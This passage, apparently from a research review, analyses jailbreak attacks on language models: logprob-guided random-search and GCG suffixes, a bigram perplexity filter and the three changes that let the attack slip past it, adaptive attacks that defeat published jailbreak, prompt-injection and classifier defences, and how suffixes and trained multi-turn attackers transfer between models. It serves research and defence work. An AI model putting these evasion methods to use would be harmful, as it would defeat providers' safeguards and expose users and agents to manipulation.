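| Llama-3.2-3B | 24% | 94% | 91% |
| Gemma-7B | 14% | 46% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 94% | 91% |
| Starling-7B | 61% | 96% | 96% |
| Vicuna-13B | 70% | 98% | 95% |
| Average | 28% | 89% | 82% |

Three other attacks did worse than GCG on average. AutoDAN succeeded on 22% of requests, PAIR on 13%, and BEAST, which builds a fluent suffix one token at a time, on 10%.

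This is strong evidence that the high rates from 2024 did not depend on the particular requests or on GPT-4's leniency. The judge still had several chances to accept a failed answer, because the researchers graded up to ten answers from different stages of each search. With a false-acceptance rate of 4% and independent errors, the judge would accept at least one of ten failed answers 34% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since the answers come from the same request and similar suffixes. The judge also missed 18% of real jailbreaks in the hand-labelled data, and such misses lower the reported rate.

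Boreiko and colleagues compared how much computation attacks need by counting arithmetic operations. The count includes any helper models an attack uses, so they could compare a search that needs thousands of short queries with an attack that needs a few long conversations. Random search needed the fewest operations and was also the most successful attack.

The count favours random search by leaving out the work that went into the template and the prepared suffix. The researchers point out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would appear to have a count of zero. In this comparison GCG had neither a template nor a prepared suffix, so the gap between 89% and 28% doesn't fairly compare the two search methods. When *Claudini* removed such aids, GCG was clearly the better optimiser.

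Newer models weren't safer. Within the Llama family, the 2023 Llama-2-7B was the most robust and Llama-3.1-8B the least. This may be partly because every model received the safety system prompt that Llama 2's developers wrote. Gemma-7B did best overall because it tended to refuse just after the target token.

### A perplexity filter

Random suffixes don't look like ordinary text, so a provider could try to block them before they reach the model. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are unlikely to follow one another. Earlier filters computed it with a language model, but Boreiko and colleagues used a bigram model, which only counts how often one token follows another. They took the counts from about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers, forum posts and code.

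Let C(u, w) be the number of times token w follows token u, and C(u) the number of times u occurs. The probability of w after u is

P(w | u) = C(u, w) / C(u),

with 1 added to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. For a window of W tokens, the perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities of its W − 1 pairs:

PPL = [1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w_W | w_{W−1})]^(1/(W−1)).

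Suppose "fruit" follows "fresh" with probability 0.02 and "salad" follows "fruit" with probability 0.05. The perplexity of "fresh fruit salad" is the square root of 50 × 20, or about 32. If the corresponding probabilities for "fresh seven carburettor" are one in a million and one in ten million, its perplexity is about 3.2 million.

The filter checks every window of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if the perplexity of any window exceeds 38,276. The researchers chose this threshold so that 99.9% of windows of natural text would pass, and a similar share of ordinary user prompts passed. Short windows help because a long stretch of normal text could mask a strange suffix if the filter averaged over the whole prompt.

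When attacks took no account of the filter, it cut the success rate of random search from 89% to 0% and that of GCG from 28% to about 1%. (The paper prints 9% for GCG, which is the sum of the ten models' rates rather than their average.) PAIR's success rate hardly changed, because a language model writes its prompts and they read like ordinary text.

The adapted random search succeeded on 82% of requests. Boreiko and colleagues made three changes:

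1. Before the search starts, they randomly alter any part of the starting prompt that fails the filter until it passes.
2. They draw new tokens only from the 100,000 most common pairs.
3. They keep a change only if it improves the score and the new prompt passes the filter.

The constraint still leaves a huge number of suffixes. For example, if the 100,000 pairs connected 1,000 common tokens, and each token could be followed by 100 others, 1,000 × 100^24, or 10^51, suffixes of 25 tokens would be possible. The suffix doesn't have to make sense either, because the filter checks only adjacent pairs, and several common pairs can offset a rare one in the same window.

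On Llama-2-7B, adapting the attack to the filter reduced the typical perplexity of the suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the filter's limit. It also lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, compared with only one point on Llama-3.1-8B. Even the unadapted attack used more common token pairs on Llama-3.1-8B than on Llama-2-7B. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that Meta had trained the newer model to resist gibberish, which would have pushed the search towards more natural text from the start.

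A stricter filter stops more attacks but also blocks more ordinary text. When the threshold let through only 95% of natural text, the adapted attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B never rose much above 25% in a test with 50 requests. Few providers would accept a filter that blocks one ordinary input in 20.

Even at the lenient threshold, the filter rejects many requests in some languages other than English. It rejected 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, but 29.0% of their German translations, 37.7% of the French and 68.7% of the Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean. Boreiko and colleagues say the filter generalises well on average, but a service with many German or Finnish users could hardly use it in this form.

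Filtering by perplexity computed by Llama-2-7B itself gave no more protection than the bigram filter. On the same 50 requests, the adapted attack succeeded on 62% with either filter, compared with 90% without one. The attack took about 4.5 times as much computation against the language-model filter as against the bigram filter. Earlier attacks may therefore have failed to get past such filters because they used too little computation.

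### Defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* found the same pattern across a wider range of defences. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

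Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, RPO and Circuit Breakers. RPO adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent harmful answers. The team's reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it on 98% of HarmBench requests, and a gradient-based attack on 96%. Circuit Breakers trains the model on adversarial examples, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it every time.

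Most of the other defences protect AI agents from prompt injection. Two that mark or repeat the trusted instructions had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and checks whether it still takes the same actions. The search got past it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% when the attacker did.

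Four of the defences were classifiers that screen text for attacks. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. It received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, so it could detect small improvements, as random search does with logprobs. A provider that returns only a block or an error gives the attacker much less information.

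The study did not use random token changes guided by logprobs. Many of its successful prompts looked like ordinary instructions, which a perplexity filter would not catch. The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computation because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much computation an attack would need. They conclude that classifiers are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. More than 500 people took part in an attack competition, and collectively they succeeded on all of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search.

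The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because an automated judge is also a model that an attack can fool. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that GCG, with access to the dedicated classifier's weights, reversed 21 of 30 confident and correct verdicts that an answer was a jailbreak. An attacker could use the same weakness to get a harmful answer past a filter.

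The 2026 attacks in *Claudini* on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open classifier, worked by making it skip its usual reasoning and return a "safe" verdict. A full jailbreak also requires the same prompt to make the model behind the classifier answer, and *Claudini* did not test whether one prompt could do both.

A filter on the model's output is a different obstacle for random search because it can check the finished answer without seeing the suffix. A successful attack produces the kind of text the filter is designed to catch, and the logprob of "Sure" does not indicate whether the answer will pass. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggested that their methods could be extended to such systems, but did not try it.

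### Tests on current models

Two searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no test of log-probability random search on a current frontier model, though one may have appeared elsewhere. One obvious reason is that these models don't expose the log-probabilities the attack needs. The newest results found for this attack are from 2024 for commercial models and 2025 for small open ones.

Recent benchmarks use other attacks. *aiXamine* (August 2026) scores models from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more robust models. It combines PAIR with two sets of more direct attacks, Jailbroken and Cipher.

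| Model (August 2026 results) | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | 96.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 41.0 | 99.1 | 71.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.0 | 99.1 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.0 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 84.2 | 64.9 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved considerably between generations. Nearly all of the newer models resist the direct attacks, while PAIR still separates them clearly.

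However, a high score against PAIR is weak evidence that a model resists random search. In the 2024 tests, PAIR succeeded on only 10% of requests to Llama-2-7B, while the random-search attack succeeded on all of them. Qwen3.5 could have a similar weakness, which anyone with its weights could test.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) uses "random search" differently, to mean randomly combining ready-made attack components, such as invented earlier turns of a conversation or text placed in a tool's output, without using logprobs to guide the choice. Combinations chosen by experts worked better on every model that was susceptible at all, and the improvement over random combinations was generally largest where the random ones had already done well.

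Reasoning models raise a separate difficulty because their first token usually belongs to the reasoning, so a high probability of "Sure" there would be weak evidence that the model will comply. An attacker would have to choose a different target, such as a sequence that skips the reasoning, as *Claudini* did with the OpenAI classifier. The model could also identify the request as harmful during its reasoning.

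The available evidence suggests that reasoning alone offers little protection. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) ran 35 types of attack on reasoning models and on comparable models without reasoning. On average, 42.5% of the attacks succeeded against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. DeepSeek-R1 did about four percentage points better than its non-reasoning counterpart, while a Qwen reasoning model did no better than its counterpart. These averages cover many kinds of attack, so they don't show how a reasoning model would respond to an optimised suffix.

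## How well the prompts transfer to other models

An attacker who can't read a model's logprobs can still try a suffix found on a different model. Zou and colleagues reported the first results in 2023. Their GCG suffixes, optimised on open models, succeeded on 87.9% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 53.6% to GPT-4 and 66% to Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% to Claude 2.

Suffixes usually keep working on new requests to the same model. Results are mixed for larger or smaller models in the same family. Most suffixes fail on other developers' models, though a few have succeeded almost every time. Nearly all the measurements concern GCG. For random search, the most detailed evidence across families is a test of suffixes optimized on GPT-4 against seven Claude models.

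### The 2023 figures

Zou and colleagues ran GCG three times on the same 25 requests. Two runs used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and the third added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. The researchers joined the three resulting suffixes end to end to make a fourth, then tested all four on 388 new requests.

| Added to the request (GCG, 2023) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
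|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four prompts works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

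The headline figures come from the last row, where a request counts as a success if any of the four prompts worked. The paper's text gives slightly higher rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than its table does. Each suffix from a single run succeeded on fewer than half of the requests to each model. The attack also had more chances to succeed on PaLM-2, because the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and accepted any success.

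Trying several suffixes on GPT-4 helped less than it would have if their failures had been independent. In that case, the three prompts with individually reported success rates would together have succeeded on about 65% of requests. All four together succeeded on only 46.9%, so the suffixes tended to fail on the same requests. The joined suffix did worst on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret such a long string and asked for clarification.

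GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target because Vicuna's developers had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers. The 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 amounts to eight requests out of 388 and covers only the automatic attack. In one case, the suffix worked after a researcher had Claude 2 play a word game that replaced key terms in the request.

### From one request to another

Zou and colleagues fitted a suffix to 25 requests on Llama 2, and it also worked on 84% of new ones. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment with three GCG runs per model. Their Llama 2 suffixes succeeded on an average of 50% of the requests used to find them and 38% of new ones. For Vicuna-7B, the averages were 88.5% and 75.8%.

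The drop of about 12 percentage points is modest on both models, and the runs differed from one another by much more. The best of the three Llama 2 suffixes worked on about 60% of new requests, and the standard deviation between suffixes was about 20 points. The original 84% may therefore be partly due to a lucky run or a favorable choice of 25 requests.

Meade and colleagues also tried suffixes on kinds of request that were not used in the optimisation, including hate speech and controversial topics. On four models with weaker safety training, the suffixes worked about as well on most of these new sets of requests, but noticeably worse on one called Q-Harm. The set itself may partly explain the lower rate, because one of its published examples is a harmless geography question, which no suffix could be expected to make a model answer harmfully. The requests in all the sets were of similar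 length, so the results don't show how the suffixes would do on longer ones.

Andriushchenko and colleagues use random search to fit each suffix to a single request on a single model, but report that it often works on other requests unchanged or after a little more searching. They give no separate success rate for unchanged suffixes, though the low query counts on Llama 2 suggest that most needed little adjustment.

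### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether GCG suffixes work on models that the attacker did not optimise them for. They used 13 open models: two sizes each of Gemma, Guanaco, Llama 2 and Vicuna, two versions of Starling-7B, and one model each from Koala, MPT and OpenChat.

Their measure is the rise in success over no suffix:

rise = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it).

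The subtraction matters because some models comply without any attack. Koala-7B, for example, gave harmful answers to 32% of the AdvBench requests with no suffix. A plain success rate would include those answers even though the suffix didn't cause them.

For the first experiment, they used the same three combinations of source models as in 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They optimised three suffixes for each combination, allowing up to 24 hours per suffix, and then tried them on the other models with the same 25 requests. This was a lenient test, since only the model was new.

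Suffixes from two of the three combinations had some success on MPT-7B, and those from the Vicunas alone had some on Guanaco-7B. But the mean rise in success rate was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and the beta version of Starling-7B. Because this measure can't go below zero, a mean of zero implies that none of the suffixes raised the success rate on those models.

The choice of judge probably lowered some of the other figures. Meade and colleagues used the first version of Llama Guard, which missed 52% of successful attacks in Boreiko and colleagues' hand-labelled data. Such a judge could halve a success rate but is unlikely to reduce a substantial one to zero. If ten attacks had succeeded and the judge's errors were independent, the chance of it missing all ten would be about 0.1%.

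The researchers also confirmed that GCG suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on these results because OpenAI could have patched the models without announcing it. Zou and colleagues had told the companies about the attack before publishing it.

### Preference optimisation and fine-tuning

All three models with a mean of zero had undergone preference optimisation for safety, either RLHF or direct preference optimisation. This was true of all the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models in the study and of none of the other seven. Suffixes usually failed on the preference-optimised models and often worked on the others, although OpenChat-3.5-7B also resisted them without such training.

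Optimising the suffix on a preference-optimised model did not help. Meade and colleagues tried optimising on each of the six such models, and on the two models in each family together. None of these nine sources produced suffixes that worked consistently on other models, and no suffix transferred to either Llama 2 model.

However, many of these suffixes barely worked even on the model they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B raised its rate of harmful answers by a mean of four percentage points. Two of the three produced no harmful answers, so the third must have produced three out of 25. A suffix that fails on its source model provides little evidence about transfer, so the experiment is better evidence that GCG struggles to find suffixes on such models than that working suffixes don't transfer.

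To study supervised fine-tuning further, the researchers compared five models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, and these often appeared safe. DistilLlama2-7B was a Llama 2 base model that the researchers had fine-tuned on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. Without a suffix, it gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five sets, compared with 0% for the chat model it imitated. Saferpaca-7B, fine-tuned on a general instruction set plus 2,000 safety examples, averaged 2.1%.

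GCG found effective suffixes for DistilLlama2-7B and Saferpaca-7B within the first few steps, but progressed slowly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Although DistilLlama2-7B had learned to refuse requests as Llama-2-7B-Chat does, it was much less resistant to suffixes. Meade and colleagues then took suffixes from 21 sources and recorded the best transfer to each model. These suffixes worked well on Saferpaca-7B and Koala-7B, but hardly at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B.

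It is less clear that preference optimisation itself makes the difference. Meta and Google probably also used far more safety data than the projects behind Vicuna or Koala, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of training from that of the method. The preference-optimised models resisted GCG without a template, but random search with a template worked on most requests to both Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B.

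Meade and colleagues intend their title to mean only that most GCG runs fail to find a suffix that transfers to these models, and that a suffix from a given source fails on most other models. They do not rule out that some suffix could transfer.

### From GPT-4 to Claude

Anthropic's API gave no log-probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues optimised a suffix by random search on GPT-4 Turbo and sent it to Claude models together with their template. They sampled up to 100 answers per request at a temperature of one. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% to Claude 3 Haiku and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It never succeeded on Claude 3 Opus or Claude 2.1.

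These rates combine the effect of the suffix with that of the template, which may work without any suffix. The paper's separate tests of prefilling help distinguish the two effects, because they include runs with the template and no prefill. The paper does not state outright that these runs left out the GPT-4 suffix, but they almost certainly did, since it describes prefilling as an attack that works without any search. The results also support this reading, because the same prompt is very unlikely to succeed on 2% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet in one table and 86% in another.

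The next table compares the two sets of results for a single attempt, with GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers tried two layouts, one with the whole prompt in the user's message and one with the template's rules moved into the system prompt.

| Claude model (random search, 2024) | User message, no suffix | User message, with suffix | Rules in system prompt, no suffix | Rules in system prompt, with suffix |
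|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
| Claude 2.0 | 6% | 2% | 92% | 90% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 4% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 86% | 2% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 78% | 48% | 96% |

The clearest evidence that a random-search suffix can transfer between model families comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. When the whole prompt was in the user's message, adding the suffix raised the number of successes from 1 to 43 out of 50 requests. The paper also shows one request at temperature zero that the model refused without the suffix and answered with it. The suffix also helped considerably on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

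On Claude 3 Haiku, the suffix had little effect except in combination with the system prompt. The rules alone never worked, and the suffix in the user's message worked on two requests, but together they worked on 34. Whether a suffix transfers can therefore depend on the text around it, and a tester who tried only one layout could have rated Haiku as nearly immune.

Andriushchenko and colleagues list a 100% success rate for the transfer attack on Claude 2.0, but this is not evidence of transfer, because the template succeeded on 46 of the 50 requests without the suffix and on 45 with it. On Claude Instant 1.2, adding the suffix reduced the successes from 35 to 20, perhaps because a string of odd tokens distracted the model or made the request look suspicious.

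The prompts never succeeded on Claude 3 Opus, even though the researchers collected up to 100 answers to each of 50 requests for every prompt layout. Prefilling worked well on Opus, so the model was not generally robust. Sonnet and Opus come from the same developer and generation, yet one suffix worked on nearly every request to Sonnet and on none to Opus. Knowing the target's family is therefore not enough to predict whether a suffix will work.

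The paper describes only one suffix from one source model, GPT-4, so another GPT-4 suffix might have worked on Opus or failed on Sonnet. It also reports no control with random tokens of the same length, so some of the effect on Sonnet could come from having any strange string in that position rather than from optimizing the suffix against GPT-4.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* adds a little evidence, citing RAILS as another gradient-free search attack that transfers to closed models.

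### From small models to larger ones

Suffixes transfer well within some model families and poorly within others. Zou and colleagues found that GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna-7B almost always worked on larger Vicunas, while Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in either direction. The Vicunas have much weaker safety training, which makes them easier targets for any suffix, and the Llama 2 suffixes often failed even on the model they were optimised on.

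Random search did somewhat better on Llama 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that their suffixes transferred to some extent from the 7B model to the 13B model, but they don't give a rate. They still repeated self-transfer for each size to get the best results. An attacker with access to the larger model's logprobs doesn't need full transfer, since a partly successful suffix can be the starting point for a new search.

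The best recent figures come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which tested GCG on AI agents that handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The attacks were prompt injections, which try to make an agent carry out a hidden instruction, rather than jailbreaks. GCG optimised 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it. An attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the action, such as sending a message. Software checked this automatically, so the results don't rely on a language model to grade the answers.

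The researchers optimised the injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. Each single-task injection targeted one situation, while the universal ones had to work across many.

| Target (GCG injections from Qwen3-4B, 2026) | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
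| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

On the larger Qwen models, the injections succeeded between about 22% and 36% of the time. On Qwen3-32B, the universal injections kept about three-quarters of their original success rate, while the single-task ones kept two-fifths. The universal injections therefore succeeded more often there, although they had succeeded less often on the original model. The injections still worked after a 60-fold increase in model size, from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. They also worked against extended reasoning, though the version that reasons at length was the hardest Qwen model to attack.

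These rates look high because the researchers kept only task pairs and runs in which the attack had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. This selection avoids the problem with the Llama 2 suffixes, but it also raises the rates, so a freshly optimised injection would transfer less often. Across the full set of tasks, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B itself only 23% to 24% of the time.

Even as a plain command with no optimised tokens, the hidden instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in the workplace-chat tasks and 20% in banking, though almost never in the other two areas. The transfer figures do not subtract this baseline, although Meade and colleagues subtracted one for jailbreaks. Some of the apparent transfer to larger Qwen models may therefore be those models following a plain command.

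### Outside the Qwen family

The same injections almost always failed on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, as the universal injections succeeded 7.7% of the time. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* concludes that GCG suffixes are largely specific to a model family.

The injections may have failed outside the Qwen family simply because those targets were better defended. They were all commercial models from leading developers, while the Qwen targets were all open models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better defenses from the effect of a different model family.

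The second explanation could matter a lot for GPT-5. The study also attacked GPT-5 directly with TAP, in which one language model writes injections in ordinary prose and revises them based on the target's responses. TAP succeeded only 4.5% to 4.7% of the time on GPT-5, compared with about 45% on Qwen3-4B. Because even an attack fitted to GPT-5 rarely succeeds, a transfer rate below 2% is weak evidence of a barrier between model families. A better test would send the Qwen injections to open models from other developers that are about as easy to attack directly as Qwen.

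A jailbreak suffix is likely to fail on models from another family, but it sometimes works. In tests by Meade and colleagues, GCG suffixes failed on most open models from other families, including OpenChat-3.5-7B, which lacked preference optimisation. They did work on some open models, such as MPT-7B. The random-search suffix from GPT-4 also worked on several Claude models.

### A small change to the weights

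Models can respond differently to suffix attacks even when they share a tokenizer, a design and nearly all their weights. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, changed three open models slightly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes a model's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, which Du and colleagues used, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The additions took up about 16 MB per model on average.

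The training was meant to defend against suffix searches by making certain rare "trap" tokens appear to improve an attacker's suffix, while making them unlikely to produce a harmful answer. A search should then either get stuck or end with a suffix containing trap tokens, which the defender can recognise.

Du and colleagues tested five attacks, including the random-search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues. On the original models, random search succeeded on 94 of 100 requests to Qwen-2.5-7B, 85 to Llama-3-8B and 77 to Vicuna-13B. On the three tuned models together, it succeeded on 15 of 300, a fall from 85% to 5%. Du and colleagues report even lower success rates because they count a jailbreak as a failure if its suffix contains a trap token, as ten of the 15 did. For the same reason, they report a success rate of zero for another attack that jailbroke the tuned models 91 times.

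These attacks ran a new search on each tuned model, so the figures measure resistance to a new search, not the transfer of an old suffix. They are still relevant to transfer because they show that a small change to the weights can greatly alter which suffixes a search finds and how often they work. A suffix found on the original model would probably work poorly on the tuned one too. An ordinary LoRA fine-tune, such as one that teaches a model a company's writing style, isn't designed to mislead suffix searches and might leave old suffixes working.

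### Attacks that hold a conversation

Attacks written in ordinary language have transferred between model families far more successfully. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to jailbreak other models in conversations of up to five turns. Their reinforcement learning method, TRACE, rewards the attacker when the target's final answer is harmful. It estimates each turn's contribution by removing that turn and having the target answer again.

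Training an attacker against one model gave uneven results on others. An attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 56% of HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B in one attempt, compared with about 80% for an attacker trained against that Llama model. That is still more than twice the 23% that Qwen2.5-3B achieved before any training.

Training against both GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B worked much better. The resulting attacker succeeded on 90.6% of HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a model it had not been trained against, compared with 87.8% for an attacker trained directly on Qwen2.5-7B. However, the attacker is itself a Qwen2.5 model, which may have given it an advantage against a target from the same family.

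The attacker also succeeded on 96.7% of requests to GPT-4o and 93.1% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models from other developers. It had five attempts per request, and a different judge, Llama Guard 4, scored the results, so these rates are not comparable with the single-attempt figures. If the five attempts were independent, the average success rate for one attempt could have been as low as 49% on GPT-4o and 41% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both would still be far higher than the success rates of GCG suffixes from Qwen3-4B on commercial models, although that study measured prompt injection on different targets.

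Here, a trained attacker is transferred to the new target rather than a fixed prompt. The attacker generates each new message based on the target's last reply, whereas a suffix stays the same whatever the target outputs. He et al. did not report replaying finished conversations on a new model, which would be the closest equivalent to reusing a suffix.

Some evidence suggests that readable text does not transfer well by itself. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* cites a large public competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. In the paper's own TAP experiments, injections that posed as urgent orders from an administrator often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, while GPT-5 usually ignored them and continued the user's task. The few that worked on GPT-5 looked like an ordinary part of the task, such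 as payment details on a bill. TRACE's success across families is therefore probably due at least as much to adapting during the conversation as to using natural language.

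## Transfer failures caused by overfitting and the search objective

A fixed suffix can't adapt to a new model, so whether it transfers depends on what the search found on the source model. One explanation for the failures is that the search overfits the suffix to the source model, so that much of the suffix's effect depends on details other models don't share.

Suppose two suffixes make a model more likely to answer "Banana" when a user asks for the name of a fruit. Suffix A raises the logprob of "Banana" by 3.0, and 2.5 of that gain would also appear on other models. Suffix B raises it by 4.0, but only 1.0 would appear elsewhere. The search ranks suffixes only by their total gain, so it selects B, which transfers worse.

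### Measuring which tokens matter

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, looked for this effect by measuring how much each token influences a model's reading of the user's intent. They added an unfinished sentence about the intent to the end of the prompt and recorded the model's scores for possible next words. Then they deleted one token from the prompt and recorded the scores again. A larger change meant the token was more important. They converted the changes into shares that add up to 100%.

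Their main example is a five-word harmful request in which two words reveal the harmful intent. They measured it alone and with a 19-token GCG suffix optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Prompt and model | Suffix | Two harmful words | Three other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone, Llama-2-7B base model | – | 41% | 59% |
| Request alone, Llama-2-7B-Chat | – | 58% | 42% |
| Request alone, Llama-2-13B-Chat | – | 58% | 42% |
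| With suffix, Llama-2-7B-Chat (source) | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| With suffix, Llama-2-13B-Chat (target) | 35% | 26% | 39% |

The base model treats the five words almost equally, while the chat models concentrate on the harmful ones. In the source model, adding the suffix removes that concentration, and the model answers. The suffix has much less influence on the 13B model, which refuses. Lin and colleagues conclude that the larger model can focus on the harmful words again.

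The figures support only part of that conclusion. On the 13B model, the harmful words average a 13% share each, and so do the other three. The suffix lost influence, but the harmful words didn't stand out as they had without the suffix, when they averaged 29% each.

The suffix's 63% share is also less impressive than it looks. The suffix would get 79% if all 24 tokens were equally important, assuming the researchers scored each token separately, as their description suggests. Some of the fall in the harmful words' share therefore comes from making the prompt longer. The comparison between the two chat models doesn't have this problem because both received the same prompt.

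Deleting one token at a time can also give misleading results. If either of two tokens is enough to produce an effect, deleting one changes little, so both look unimportant. The added sentence also prompts the model for a word about intent instead of an answer to the request, and the factors that affect that word may not determine whether the model refuses.

Lin and colleagues tested whether token order matters by cutting the suffix in half and swapping the halves. On the source model, the suffix's share fell from 63% to 40%, and the model refused. The suffix is therefore fragile even on the model it was made for, as one would expect if it were overfitted. But the same swap would also damage an ordinary sentence. And since the 13B model received the tokens in their original order, token order alone can't explain why the suffix failed there.

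All these shares come from one request. For a broader comparison on AdvBench, the researchers added up the differences in each token's unscaled importance between the two chat models. The total was 12,936 for GCG, 9,265 for PAIR and 1,868 for their own attack, which rewords the request and adds no suffix. A sum over tokens tends to be larger for longer prompts, so it favours their own attack. The gap between GCG and PAIR is more informative, because GCG's total was higher even though in the illustration it added only 19 tokens and PAIR added 130.

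Overfitting explains the transfer results less well. GCG suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 1.4% of AdvBench requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat and 1.7% to Llama-3.1-8B, but on 92.3% to Vicuna-13B and 96.1% to a 7B model from Mistral. If the suffixes depended entirely on the source model's weights, they should have failed on all four. The judge looked for refusal phrases, which inflates success rates, and some of these models might have complied without a suffix. Still, a separate harmfulness rating averaged about 3.2 out of 5 on the Vicuna and Mistral models, compared with 1.05 on the two Llama models. A target's general resistance to attacks seems to matter at least as much as how closely the suffix fits its source model.

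### The prompts that a search can reach

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, put more of the blame on the objective. Let F_A be the set of all prompts that jailbreak model A, and F_B the set that jailbreak model B. Prompts that transfer lie in both sets, F_A ∩ F_B. A search on model A doesn't explore all of F_A, but only a subset S_A of prompts that also satisfy its objective. If the search is equally likely to find any prompt in S_A, the chance that its result transfers is

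|S_A ∩ F_B| / |S_A|.

Suppose 1,000 prompts jailbreak model A, and 400 of them also jailbreak model B. A search that picked uniformly at random from the 1,000 would find a transferable prompt 40% of the time. Now suppose the search objective requires A's response to begin with one exact sentence. If only 50 of the 1,000 prompts produce that sentence, and five of those work on B, the rate falls to 10%, even though the same 400 prompts still jailbreak both models.

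Yang and colleagues argue that GCG's objective narrows the search unnecessarily. It requires a particular opening, even if the model would naturally comply in different words, and it scores every token of the target, including layout details unrelated to safety. Llama 3 and Gemma, for example, tend to put a step heading in bold after a blank line, while Llama 2 tends to use plain text after a single line break. Overcoming one model's formatting tendencies does not help a prompt work on a model with different ones.

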